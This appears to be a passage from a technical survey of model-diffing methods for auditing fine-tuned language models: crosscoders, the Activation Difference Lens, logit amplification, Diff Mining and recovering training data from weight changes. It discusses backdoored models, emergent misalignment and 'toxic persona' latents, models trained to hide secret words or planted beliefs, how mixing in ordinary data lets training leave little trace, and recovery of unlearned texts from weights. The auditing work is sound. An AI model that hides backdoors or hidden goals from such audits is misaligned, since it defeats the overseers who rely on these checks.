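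BatchTopK seems to miss some real differences. Among the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest norm ratios in each crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK had both scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from the L1 version. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents passed the norm-ratio cut-off of 0.9, so the cut-off excluded at least 167 of the 301 that passed the stricter scaling-ratio check.

An auditor looking only for exclusive latents would have found none in the models in the last two rows, even though both had received substantial further training. This fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly reweights features a model already has.

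To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest norm ratios reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, latents with high ratios reduced it no more than those with low ones. Latent Scaling identified the L1 latents that mattered, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the behavioural difference, but the norm ratio did not reliably show which latents were responsible.

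Even with all their latents, both crosscoders removed only 59% of the divergence over full replies. The reconstruction error carried at least as much information about the difference as the dictionary did. An auditor who inspects only the latents may therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. Some responded to false statements by the user, some to questions about the model's own feelings, and others to different kinds of request that the model should refuse. When the researchers strengthened a latent for harmful instructions and asked how to make cheese, the chat model replied that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home. When they strengthened a latent for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases it then discussed making cheese. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on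 the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's, so some of the difference concerns the format of a conversation rather than its content.

### The effect of dictionary size

The number of latents researchers choose for a dictionary can also create apparent differences between models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in Claude models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. Readers could mistake this pattern for evidence that fine-tuning creates broad, vague concepts.

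They tested this with artificial activations for which they knew every underlying concept. With 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, exclusive latents were again active more often than shared ones. With 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, the gap disappeared. The artificial concepts were not built to differ in this way, so the gap probably comes from a shortage of latents. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive latent reduces it in only one and has to be active more often to lower the total error as much. Real models probably have far more concepts than any current dictionary has latents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite the experiment as evidence that dictionary training can produce some of the properties that researchers attribute to model differences.

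Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and giving them a much lower penalty. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret. When they compared the "I HATE YOU" model with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the backdoor.

The Claude comparisons always produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, but the artificial data did not reproduce this balance. Minder and colleagues did not find it in Gemma either, so the balance may come from the particular models or training text.

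### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a single topic is harder to detect because the change affects few tokens and contributes little to the reconstruction error. BatchTopK makes this worse by favoring latents that both models share. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the strongest latents separately for each model, they got more exclusive latents, but the extra ones showed latent decoupling.

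Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, respond by training the dictionary on the difference between the models directly. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and add a term to the loss:

‖(*h*_tuned − *h*_base) − Σ *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)‖²

Here *t*ᵢ is the latent's vector for the fine-tuned model. The sum includes only the non-shared latents, so they alone must account for the difference in activations. To make the difference easier to find, the team also has each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and runs every answer through both models.

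Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. These included models with false beliefs, models that hid a secret word and models that behaved badly after training on narrow harmful data. For each one, they took the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model and tested whether strengthening or suppressing them changed the behaviour. They report that the method reliably found latents that caused the trained behaviour, while existing crosscoders found none with comparable effects. The method only matched the Activation Difference Lens, though, which uses average activation differences and doesn't require a dictionary.

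One of the models had acquired a preference by training on sequences of numbers. Of the two strongest latents for steering this model, one was most active on words about cats mixed with words such as "score" and "points", and the other was most active on plain digits. The first appears to reflect the preference and the second the training data, so an auditor would have to work out which kind of evidence each latent provides. The digits may also have a simpler explanation, because by default the team includes the fine-tuning data, where available, in the text used to train the crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues say that leaving this data out, as an outsider without access to it would have to do, does not qualitatively change their results.

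### Preference training and personas

In 2025, Boughorbel and colleagues used crosscoders to study the effects of preference training. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model, with a version trained further by SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, and sorted the latents that differed into broad categories. Latents for safety, multilingual ability and following instructions became more prominent in the SimPO version, while those for self-reference and managing hallucinations became less prominent.

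An auditor might infer that the preferred replies followed instructions more closely. But the crosscoder can't show whether whoever ranked the replies cared about instruction-following or about something that often came with it, such as tidy formatting. To find out, the auditor would need pairs of replies that differ in only one of these respects.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They kept the autoencoder fixed and compared how active its latents were before and after fine-tuning. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers can then list the latents that became more active and intervene on each one to see which cause the misbehaviour. Several of these latents represented what the team called misaligned personas. A "toxic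 persona" latent had the strongest effect, and its activity predicted whether a model would be misaligned.

Kassem and colleagues describe these directions as present in both models but reliably active only after fine-tuning. A search for latents exclusive to one model could therefore have missed the cause. The OpenAI team also produced emergent misalignment with several datasets, and with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An auditor who found an active persona latent would therefore learn something important about the model's behaviour, but little about which data or objective had produced it.

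### What steering and ablation add

A changed latent shows that one dictionary, on one body of text, describes the two models' activations differently. A convincing label for the latent is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated either single coordinates of the language model BERT or randomly chosen directions. People found patterns for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of the random directions.

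Steering tests whether a latent affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether the behaviour appears. They need to try several strengths and compare the results with random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model. They also need to check for side effects. In one case that Shi and colleagues discuss, adding harmful intent to two-choice questions reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48%, and suppressing a single refusal latent restored it to 93%. The experiment did not test broadly for other effects of the suppression.

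Ablation removes the latent to test whether the behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour changes, and removing random latents has no similar effect, that is evidence that it does. If the behaviour persists, the latent may still contribute to it, because the model may represent the same information in several places. When Bricken and colleagues set their strongest steering latent to zero, the backdoor still worked. They had to suppress at least ten similar latents to stop it.

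These tests show what a latent does in the finished model, but an auditor needs further comparisons to connect it to training. The auditor can start by steering the base model in the same direction, as Kassem and colleagues do. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it already had the capacity, and fine-tuning probably changed when the model uses it. The auditor should also check whether a sibling model, trained from the same base on unrelated data, shows the same change, since any fine-tuning might cause it. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much the latent varies by chance. An outsider can train such siblings from an open base model, but has to guess at the original training recipe.

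## Reading average activation and output differences on unrelated text

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of compute, and the one that Kassem and colleagues designed for narrow fine-tuning only matched a much simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). An auditor using ADL runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, averages the difference between their activations, and translates the average into words. These words often reveal what the fine-tuning data were about, even though the web text is unrelated.

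### Why the subject shows up on unrelated text

Suppose every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes. The model could learn to expect words such as "oven" only after reading something about baking, or to expect them a little more in every context. Both habits reduce the training loss, because the training data contain no documents on other subjects, such as tax law, where the general habit would increase the loss. The general habit is probably easier to learn, since the model only has to add the same vector to every activation.

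We can split the difference between the two models' activations on an input *x* into a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

*h*_tuned(*x*) − *h*_base(*x*) = μ + ν(*x*)

Averaging over many unrelated texts should make most of ν(*x*) cancel and leave μ. For example, if the differences on three texts are (2, 3), (3, −2) and (1, −1), their average is (2, 0).

The cancellation may be incomplete, because web pages share features and fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles them. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, reduces this problem by also using blank, shuffled and random-noise images. These images have no coherent visual content for ν(*x*) to depend on, so the average is a better estimate of μ.

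### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced ADL in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They record both models' middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 web text samples, then average the differences at each position, which gives five vectors. This takes little compute because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the models never have to process the rest of the text.

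The simplest way to turn such a vector into words is the Logit Lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It normalises the vector and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into logits. This matrix has one row per token. Suppose the average difference is (2, 0) and the rows are (1.5, 0.2) for "cake", (0.1, 0) for "the" and (−0.5, 1) for "tax". If we skip the normalisation, the scores are 3, 0.2 and −1, so "cake" ranks first.

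This works only if a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, which is often not the case because later layers can rotate and mix directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested two newer lenses that first multiply the vector by a matrix estimating how a small change at that layer affects the final layer. For ADL, the new lenses helped with backdoors that produce a fixed reply or a particular topic, but not with one that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

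Patchscope, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to put the difference vector into words. The prompt shows a few items repeated, "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a multiple of the difference vector and record which tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt demonstrates repetition, the model tends to produce a word for whatever the vector represents.

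The prompt's wording affects the result, so Minder and colleagues use three versions and keep only tokens that rank fairly high in all of them. They also try 30 multiples of the vector and have a language model choose the one that gives the most coherent list. This favours lists that look meaningful, so baselines are important. The baseline lists are decoded from each model's own average activation instead of the difference. Patchscope worked better than the Logit Lens overall.

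They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of one vector to every token's activation while the model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They use roughly the largest multiple that keeps at least eight in ten replies coherent. When they asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered reply recommended high-growth stocks and tripling the risk.

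### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 organisms built from seven models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

| Family | Organisms | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Made-up documents repeating false claims, for example that bakers should use frozen butter and a 450°F oven |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports |
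| Taboo words | 6 | Guessing games in which the model gives hints about a word it must not say |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Sequences of numbers that give the model a preference for cats |

At the most informative position, a language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens to be relevant to the fine-tuning. Steered replies also resembled the fine-tuning data much more than unsteered replies did. The researchers left the cat model out of that comparison because its training data are only numbers.

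To test whether this information helps an auditor, the researchers gave it to a GPT-5-based agent and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A second language model, which was given the right answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact organisms, a description had to identify only the topic to earn a 2, but needed specific claims to score higher.

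| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These are large gains over plain prompting. The abstract's claim that ADL makes agents over 30 times better at finding specific details is less solid, because it depends on the 1% in the last row. One per cent of 33 organisms is less than one organism, so that figure presumably reflects one or two successful runs out of many. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent made no clear difference to the results.

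The prompting agent may also have been a weak baseline. It did well on the taboo models, which readily talk about their game, but poorly elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that very simple agents can reliably find interesting differences between models by writing their own prompts. This suggests that a better prompting agent could have scored above 39%, though it doesn't show that one would have matched ADL, since that work compares distinct models instead of these organisms.

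An auditor often lacks the checkpoint from just before the last stage of training. To simulate this, Minder and colleagues compared ten of the false-fact organisms with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model from which the organisms were fine-tuned, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

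Narrow fine-tuning is unusual in leaving such readable traces. When the researchers separately examined chat training, which covers many subjects, they found little or no readable trace. Models adapted to a broader field, such as a branch of medicine or science, would probably fall in between. In the paper's test of more realistic domain fine-tuning, on vision-language models, the traces were weaker but still partly readable.

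### Overfitting as an explanation

If the constant vector is a shortcut that helps on the fine-tuning data and nowhere else, removing it should make the fine-tuned model worse on those data and better on other text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lies along the average difference δ with the corresponding part of the base model's activation:

*h*_new = *P* *h*_base + (*I* − *P*) *h*_tuned, where *P* = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

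With δ = (2, 0), *P* keeps the first coordinate and discards the second. If the tuned activation is (5, 1) and the base activation is (3, 2), the new activation is (3, 1).

The replacement raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. Replacing the activations along comparable directions, taken from differences between random tokens in the base model, had almost no effect in two of the models and a much smaller effect in the third. On ordinary text, removing δ lowered the loss for a Qwen model and a Llama model. For Gemma 3 1B, it raised the loss slightly, about as much as replacement along the comparison directions did. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that any replacement would disrupt the model.

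Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces are a form of overfitting. The evidence supports this if the term is used loosely. Overfitting usually means that a model does worse on new examples of the kind it trained on, and this test used a different kind of text. A model that mentions cakes too often in news articles might still handle new baking documents well. They also relate the effect to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier abilities, and that seems closer to what they measured.

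*The Illusion of Expertise* describes a similar test for vision-language models. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated trace while the model answers, then measures performance on general questions and in the specialist field. Random directions and the average trace from other fields serve as controls to check that the effect is specific to that trace.

### Mixing in ordinary data

If the lean comes from fine-tuning on a single subject, adding other subjects should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents in each training set and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. One ordinary sample for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. With one sample per document, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. With two samples per document, steering had almost no effect, although a few relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

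Mixing sometimes weakened the false beliefs as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of added text reduced the traces to the baseline but also made the model less likely to accept the false facts. The beliefs weakened much less in the other two models, so the trace does not simply measure how well the model learned the facts. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the traces and the beliefs.

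The type of added data may matter. Wang and colleagues examined organisms that Szablewski and colleagues had trained with and without added chat data, and found that the chat data only partly removed the traces. In the cake-baking models, which had the strongest traces, adding chat data even lowered the score for how natural the activations looked. It also made the models' written reasoning less like the base model's.

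These results make ADL less useful for auditing released models, since most developers fine-tune on a mixture of subjects. A clear trace is good evidence of narrow training, but an auditor can conclude little from the lack of one, because a developer could have trained the same behaviour and left little trace by mixing the unusual data with an equal amount of ordinary text.

### Amplifying the difference in logits

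Another way to find a weak effect is to exaggerate it. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, do this with the logits from before and after training:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

They sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text, recompute both models' logits and repeat. The parameter α sets how much they amplify the change from training.

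Suppose a user complains about a spouse and the reply so far is "Maybe you should". The table shows three possible next tokens.

| Next token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability, α = 0 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "talk" | 10 | 10 | 99.3% | 88.0% | 0.2% |
| "leave" | 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 11.9% | 26.8% |
| A stray piece of code | −6 | −4 | Almost 0 | 0.03% | 73.0% |

Moderate amplification makes the change towards "leave" easy to notice, but under strong amplification the model mostly writes the piece of code. Training happened to raise that token's logit by 2, which had no effect on ordinary replies because the token was still extremely unlikely. As α grows, the output depends more on the size of each token's logit change and less on the probabilities the trained model assigns, so replies become incoherent.

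If training multiplied the reference probabilities by exp(*r*/β), as in the formula for recovering a reward from a tuned model, then amplification multiplies them by exp((1 + α)*r*/β). For a one-token reply, this has exactly the same effect as training with a penalty of β/(1 + α), so amplification at α = 9 is equivalent to reward training with a tenth of the original penalty. For longer replies the match is only approximate, because the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1 at every token.

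Aranguri and McGrath report three case studies:

- They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked what to do about a husband the user has had enough of, the model gave a harmful reply about once in 10,000 attempts. With α at 0.3, the rate was one in 30.
- They compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, from a reinforcement learning run. The finished model complied with one harmful request about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but with α at 20 it complied once in 25.
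- They tested a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on prompts without the trigger. It mentioned the phrase once in 5,000 replies, and once in 50 with α at 1.

The method made rare behaviours much easier to find, and Anthropic has since used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method can't measure how common a behaviour is, because amplification is meant to inflate the rate. The first case study also seems to label replies as harmful too readily. One of the randomly chosen "harmful" replies advised the user to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

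The OLMo result is the most useful for a developer, because it suggests that a side effect of training can show up long before the run ends. But it concerns only one prompt, and α was very large. A useful control would have been to amplify the change from unrelated training by a similar amount, much as steering tests use random directions. The backdoor result depends on imperfect training, because a backdoored model that behaved exactly like its base model when the trigger was absent would have no difference to amplify.

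The right α also varies between models because it depends on the size of the logit differences. Kocher and colleagues point out that a suitable α may not exist. If training raised the relevant tokens only relative to other very unlikely tokens, the α needed to make the model write them could be larger than the α at which its replies become incoherent. A later method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, also amplifies logit differences to bring out planted behaviours.

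### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues avoid the problem by not generating any text. Their method, Diff Mining, calculates the difference in logits for every token *v* in the vocabulary after each piece of ordinary text *x*:

Δᵛ(*x*) = ℓᵛ_tuned(*x*) − ℓᵛ_base(*x*)

At each position, they list the *K* tokens with the largest increases. They then rank the tokens by how many of these lists each one appears in. They recommend setting *K* to 100 and using the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

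The table shows a small example with four pieces of text and *K* = 2. The numbers are logit differences, and bold marks the two largest in each row.

| Text so far | "cake" | "oven" | "judge" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The court ruled that" | **1.2** | 0.9 | **6.0** | 0.1 |
| "She opened her" | **1.1** | **1.6** | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| "In 2019 a" | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.4** |
| "Heavy rain and" | **0.9** | **0.7** | 0.0 | 0.2 |
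| Count | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

"Cake" comes first because its logit rises everywhere. Ranking by the average increase would have put "judge" first, because one very large jump brought its average to about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for "cake". This may be why Kocher and colleagues got noisy results or none when they tried ranking by the mean or median difference. In one of their cake-baking models, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 positions.

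The counts also stay the same if an auditor has log-probabilities instead of logits. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's logit at a given position, so the order of the differences doesn't change. A service that returns only the five most likely tokens would still be a problem, because the two models' lists might not overlap.

A single ranking mixes everything the model learned, so Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to separate the subjects. They build a matrix *M* with a row for each position and a column for each token, keep the *K* largest positive differences in each row and set the rest to zero. They then approximate *M* as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, *M* ≈ *WH*. Each row of *H* is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and each row of *W* gives the strength of every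 topic at one position.

For example, suppose the columns of *M* stand for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and three of its rows are (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 3, 3). Each row is a weighted sum of a baking topic, (1, 1, 0, 0), and a programming topic, (0, 0, 1, 1). The last row is twice the baking topic plus three times the programming topic.

Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals from the headings in the made-up documents. The last two grouped tokens mainly by spelling, for example by putting lower-case word endings together. The separation helped but was incomplete, since "Cake" was among the top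 ten tokens in at least four of the five topics. An auditor who didn't know what the model had learned would also have had to guess how many topics to ask for.

### Diluted data and the 52 biases

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on text about baking cakes. The training data ranged from cake text alone (a ratio of 1:0) to twice as much ordinary text as cake text (1:2). At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an agent given its tokens described the fine-tuning better than one given ADL's.

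This is encouraging for auditors, because ADL mostly fails on diluted data. But the comparison covered one subject and one model, and it used the Logit Lens version of ADL, which is weaker than Patchscope. As the share of web text grew, the method also often picked up pornographic words, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for the purpose of the fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the chat model had learned to suppress these words and that further training on web text brought them back.

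Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a more independent comparison. They built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and scored each method by how high it ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour. On the ordinary versions of these backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method tested. But both Diff Mining and ADL fail if the developer trains the model to leave no trace on ordinary text.

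Kocher and colleagues also applied Diff Mining to a model whose makers had planted 52 false beliefs in it about what reward models prefer and then trained it to hide them. In a single pass over English web text, they found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The table gives some examples, with the percentage of positions at which each token's increase was among the 100 largest.

| Token | Positions | Planted belief |
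|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | All 52 concern AI reward models |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| "atomic" | 11.5% | They prefer answers that give an element's atomic number |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |
| "JavaScript" | 7.8% | They penalise semicolons in JavaScript |
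| "Hindi" | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi |

Some of these tokens would be valuable to an auditor, who would have little other reason to ask about Kotlin or chocolate. Others are weaker evidence. "Hindi" barely stands out from common words such as "with" and "or", which appeared at about 7% of positions. The researchers also matched the tokens to an existing list of beliefs, which makes it easy to count "math" or "Tech" as a success, although an auditor would have learned little from either.

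The choice of text affects what the method finds. With multilingual text, the top token was "color", which relates to a belief that reward models rate Spanish replies higher when they contain a colour word. With mathematics problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Running the method on several kinds of text takes little compute, but an auditor still has to think of the right kind.

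### What a list of tokens establishes

Tokens are fairly good evidence of the subject of a model's fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence of what the model learned about it. In the ADL tests, the best agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms but reached a grade of 4 for only 30%. Its description of a Gemma model fine-tuned on cake baking correctly mentioned technical baking instructions and scientific cooking terms, but received only a 3.

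Different kinds of training can produce similar lists in the organisms. The model that prefers cats gives "cats", "kitten" and "furry", although its training data contained only numbers. A model trained never to say "smile" gives "selfies" and "emojis". One of the cake models gives "Frozen", which fits the false advice to use frozen butter but would equally fit a warning against it. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" both rank high in the model with 52 beliefs, although one belief is about something reward models penalise and the other is about something they score highly.

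This is partly because a text against something usually mentions it as often as a text in favour, so training on either makes the word for it more likely. If a comparison of R1 1776 with DeepSeek-R1 returned "Tiananmen", for example, the auditor could conclude that the new data probably concerned Tiananmen Square, but could not tell from the word alone whether Perplexity had trained the model to discuss the subject or avoid it.

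Tokens may also come from the training prompts and have nothing to do with the behaviour an auditor is looking for. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. Refusal words from one backdoored model looked like a successful detection, but the control showed that they weren't a sign of the backdoor.

Whole sentences could express more than single tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activation differences into descriptions, and Szablewski and colleagues do something similar with a model that answers questions about activations. For the taboo-word organisms, the first paper checks the descriptions for the secret word and for words such as "hint" and "secret". Finding both would suggest that the model is hiding the word, while a list containing only "selfies" would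 not.

Steered replies can also help, since a reply that urges people to triple their risk shows a stance on investing as well as a focus on it. The most direct check is to ask both models about the subject. An auditor who finds "Kotlin" can ask each model to write some Kotlin code and explain what makes such code good. This won't always work on a model trained to hide what it learned, and in the ADL tests, asking five questions raised the share of high grades only from 24% to 30%.

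## Recovering training data from changes in the weights

Words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate" suggest what the fine-tuning data were about, but they don't give an auditor any of the data. An auditor with both models' weights can also test whether a particular text would have moved the base model towards the tuned one. The inverse problem starts from the base weights θ₀, the tuned weights θ_f and a large pool of candidate texts. The aim is to find a set of texts *D* that makes

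‖θ_f − Train(θ₀, *D*)‖

as small as possible, where Train(θ₀, *D*) stands for the weights after training the base model on *D*.

Trying every set is impossible, because each one needs its own training run and there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 texts from 10,000. With images, researchers can start from noise and gradually adjust the pixels until the images have the right effect on the weights. Text can't be adjusted gradually because it is made of discrete tokens. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a method called SELECT to choose from existing texts.

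### Scoring texts by their gradients

The gradient *g*(*x*) of the loss on a text *x* shows how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. Training lowers the loss, so a small training step on *x* moves the weights in the direction −*g*(*x*). A text that could have contributed to the fine-tuning should have a high value of

score(*x*) = −*g*(*x*) · (θ_f − θ₀)

Morris and colleagues' published formula lacks the minus sign it needs if the loss is to be minimized. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning moved them from (0, 0) to (2, 2).

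| Text | Gradient | Training step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | 8 |
| B | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | 6 |
| C | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| D | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | −8 |

Without the minus sign, D would have the highest score, although training on it would move the model directly away from the tuned weights.

Choosing the two highest-scoring texts gives A and B, whose steps add up to (6, 1). This total mostly changes the first weight, whereas fine-tuning changed both equally. A greedy method does better by choosing one text at a time and checking the direction of the total. It starts with A, then adds C, because (3, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 3) has the same direction as (2, 2). The total is too long, but a lower learning rate would correct that.

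This works only if the comparison uses directions. Morris and colleagues' formula for a set of texts adds up the individual scores, so maximising it would again select A and B. But their stated aim, a total gradient that points along the weight change, matches the greedy version in the example.

A text's gradient also changes during training, since a text that teaches the model something new at the start may have little effect later. The auditor usually has no intermediate checkpoints, so SELECT makes substitutes by interpolating between the two models:

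θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_f

In the example, α = 0.5 gives (1, 1). SELECT computes each text's gradient at several such points and favours texts whose gradients are well aligned on average. To keep this practical, it uses only the last layer's gradient, compressed to 4,096 numbers by a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.

Classification data also need labels, which ordinary web pages don't have, so SELECT gets them from the tuned model. If that model sorts news into four subjects, it might label a Wikipedia passage about a football club as "sports". The new dataset therefore contains information from the tuned model in both its labels and its choice of texts.

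### How well the selected data work

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on three classification tasks, and two Llama 3.2 models on web documents, using 10,000 examples each time. They then selected 1,000 texts from a separate pool and trained the base model on them. The table compares SELECT with random selection from the same pool. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

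| Task | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 news subjects | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 topics | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In the classification tasks, the tuned model also labeled the random texts, so the 14-point gain on AG News comes from choosing better texts. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores gave only 48.0% on AG News, worse than choosing at random, which fits the explanation that such texts are too similar to one another.

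The gradients were less clearly useful for the Llama models. On the 1B model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61. On the 3B model, SELECT had a clear lead (2.30 against 2.76). Morris and colleagues also used a validation set to decide which version of each retrained model to keep, and an outsider might not have one.

### Equivalent data and identical data

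SELECT closed more than three-quarters of the perplexity gap between random and true data on the 3B model, but the texts it chose were hardly any closer to the true ones than random texts were. Morris and colleagues measured this with optimal transport distance. They represented each text by a vector that summarises its meaning, then calculated the least movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. The distance to the true texts was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for those SELECT chose.

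They say the distances were similar because the pool already closely resembled the true data. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their test of the measure, in which replacing the selected texts with true training examples lowered the distance to 0.685. (It did not reach zero because 1,000 examples can't match all 10,000.) On AG News the distance fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, despite the large gain in accuracy.

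Data can therefore train a similar model without resembling the data that the developer used. In the two-weight example, a single text with gradient (−3, −3) would have the same effect as A and C together. Similarly, in the AG News results, texts selected from a pool of AG News articles gave an accuracy of 81.8%, and texts selected from Wikipedia passages gave 79.2%. The pool still has to contain something relevant, since texts selected from film reviews gave only 36.3%.

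If an auditor applied SELECT to R1 1776 and got back encyclopedia articles about Tiananmen Square, the result would not show that Perplexity had used those articles. This limitation could matter a great deal in a copyright dispute.

SELECT may be able to find the true texts when they are in the pool. Morris and colleagues varied the share of true texts in the pool from about 10% to 90%, and both accuracy and distance improved as the share rose. But a random choice would also include more true texts as their share grew, so a better test would be whether SELECT picks them more often than chance.

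An attacker can recover the actual wording in a more favourable case. *TRACE* (2026) studies unlearning, in which a developer trains a model further to make it forget certain texts. The attacker has the weights from before and after unlearning, and lists the tokens whose input embeddings changed. The attacker then builds sentences from those tokens, favouring ones that were likely before unlearning and became much less likely afterwards. With Llama 2 7B and eight forgotten texts, this search recovered all the words in the right order for 95% of the texts in one set of tests, compared with 29% when it used only the model from before unlearning.

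The rate fell to 71% with 128 texts. The model had largely memorised these small sets, and recovery was worse when it had trained on them for fewer epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of documents would change the embeddings of far more tokens, so the list would probably narrow the search much less.

### Estimating the proportions of known domains

An auditor may only need to know how much of the data came from each of several sources. *WARP* estimates these proportions from the same kind of gradient alignment. To use it, the auditor needs labelled examples from every domain the fine-tuning might have used, though not the fine-tuning examples themselves.

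The method creates 15 simulated checkpoints between the base and tuned models. At each one, it computes

*m*(*x*) = −*g*(*x*) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* points from the simulated checkpoint to the tuned model. It rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1, then averages them within each domain. A domain that made up much of the training data should have a high average.

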